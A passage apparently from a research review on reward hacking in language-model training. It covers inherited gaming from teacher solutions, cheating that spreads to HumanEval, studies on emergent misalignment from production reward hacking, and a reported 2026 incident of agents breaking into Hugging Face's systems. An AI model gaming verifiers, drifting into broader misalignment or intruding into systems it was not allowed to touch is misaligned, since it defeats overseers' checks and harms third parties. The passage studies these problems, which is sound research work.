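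This is a risk for methods that use a teacher's answers only where the learner fails, because the teacher is more likely to be stuck on those problems too. According to Gupta and Joshi, filtering the teacher's solutions by true correctness removes this inherited gaming. True correctness is easy to check for number puzzles, but for many tasks the designer has no measure of it other than the verifier.

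### From gaming to wider misalignment

Gaming learned on one task can spread to others. Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on the study's puzzles carried the behaviour over to HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming problems. Wong and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) for evidence that models can progress from simple forms of gaming to more complex ones.

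They also mention a 2026 incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unchecked reward hacking is one proposed explanation, but the training experiments above do not establish that it was the cause.

The most serious concern is that a model rewarded for cheating may become less trustworthy in ways unrelated to the original loophole. Li and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward hacking in a company's production training generalised into broader misalignment. Wong and colleagues point out that earlier experiments of this kind used prompts or fine-tuning to make the models more likely to game the reward. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of what can happen once a model learns to cheat than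 of how often ordinary training on hard problems would have the same result.
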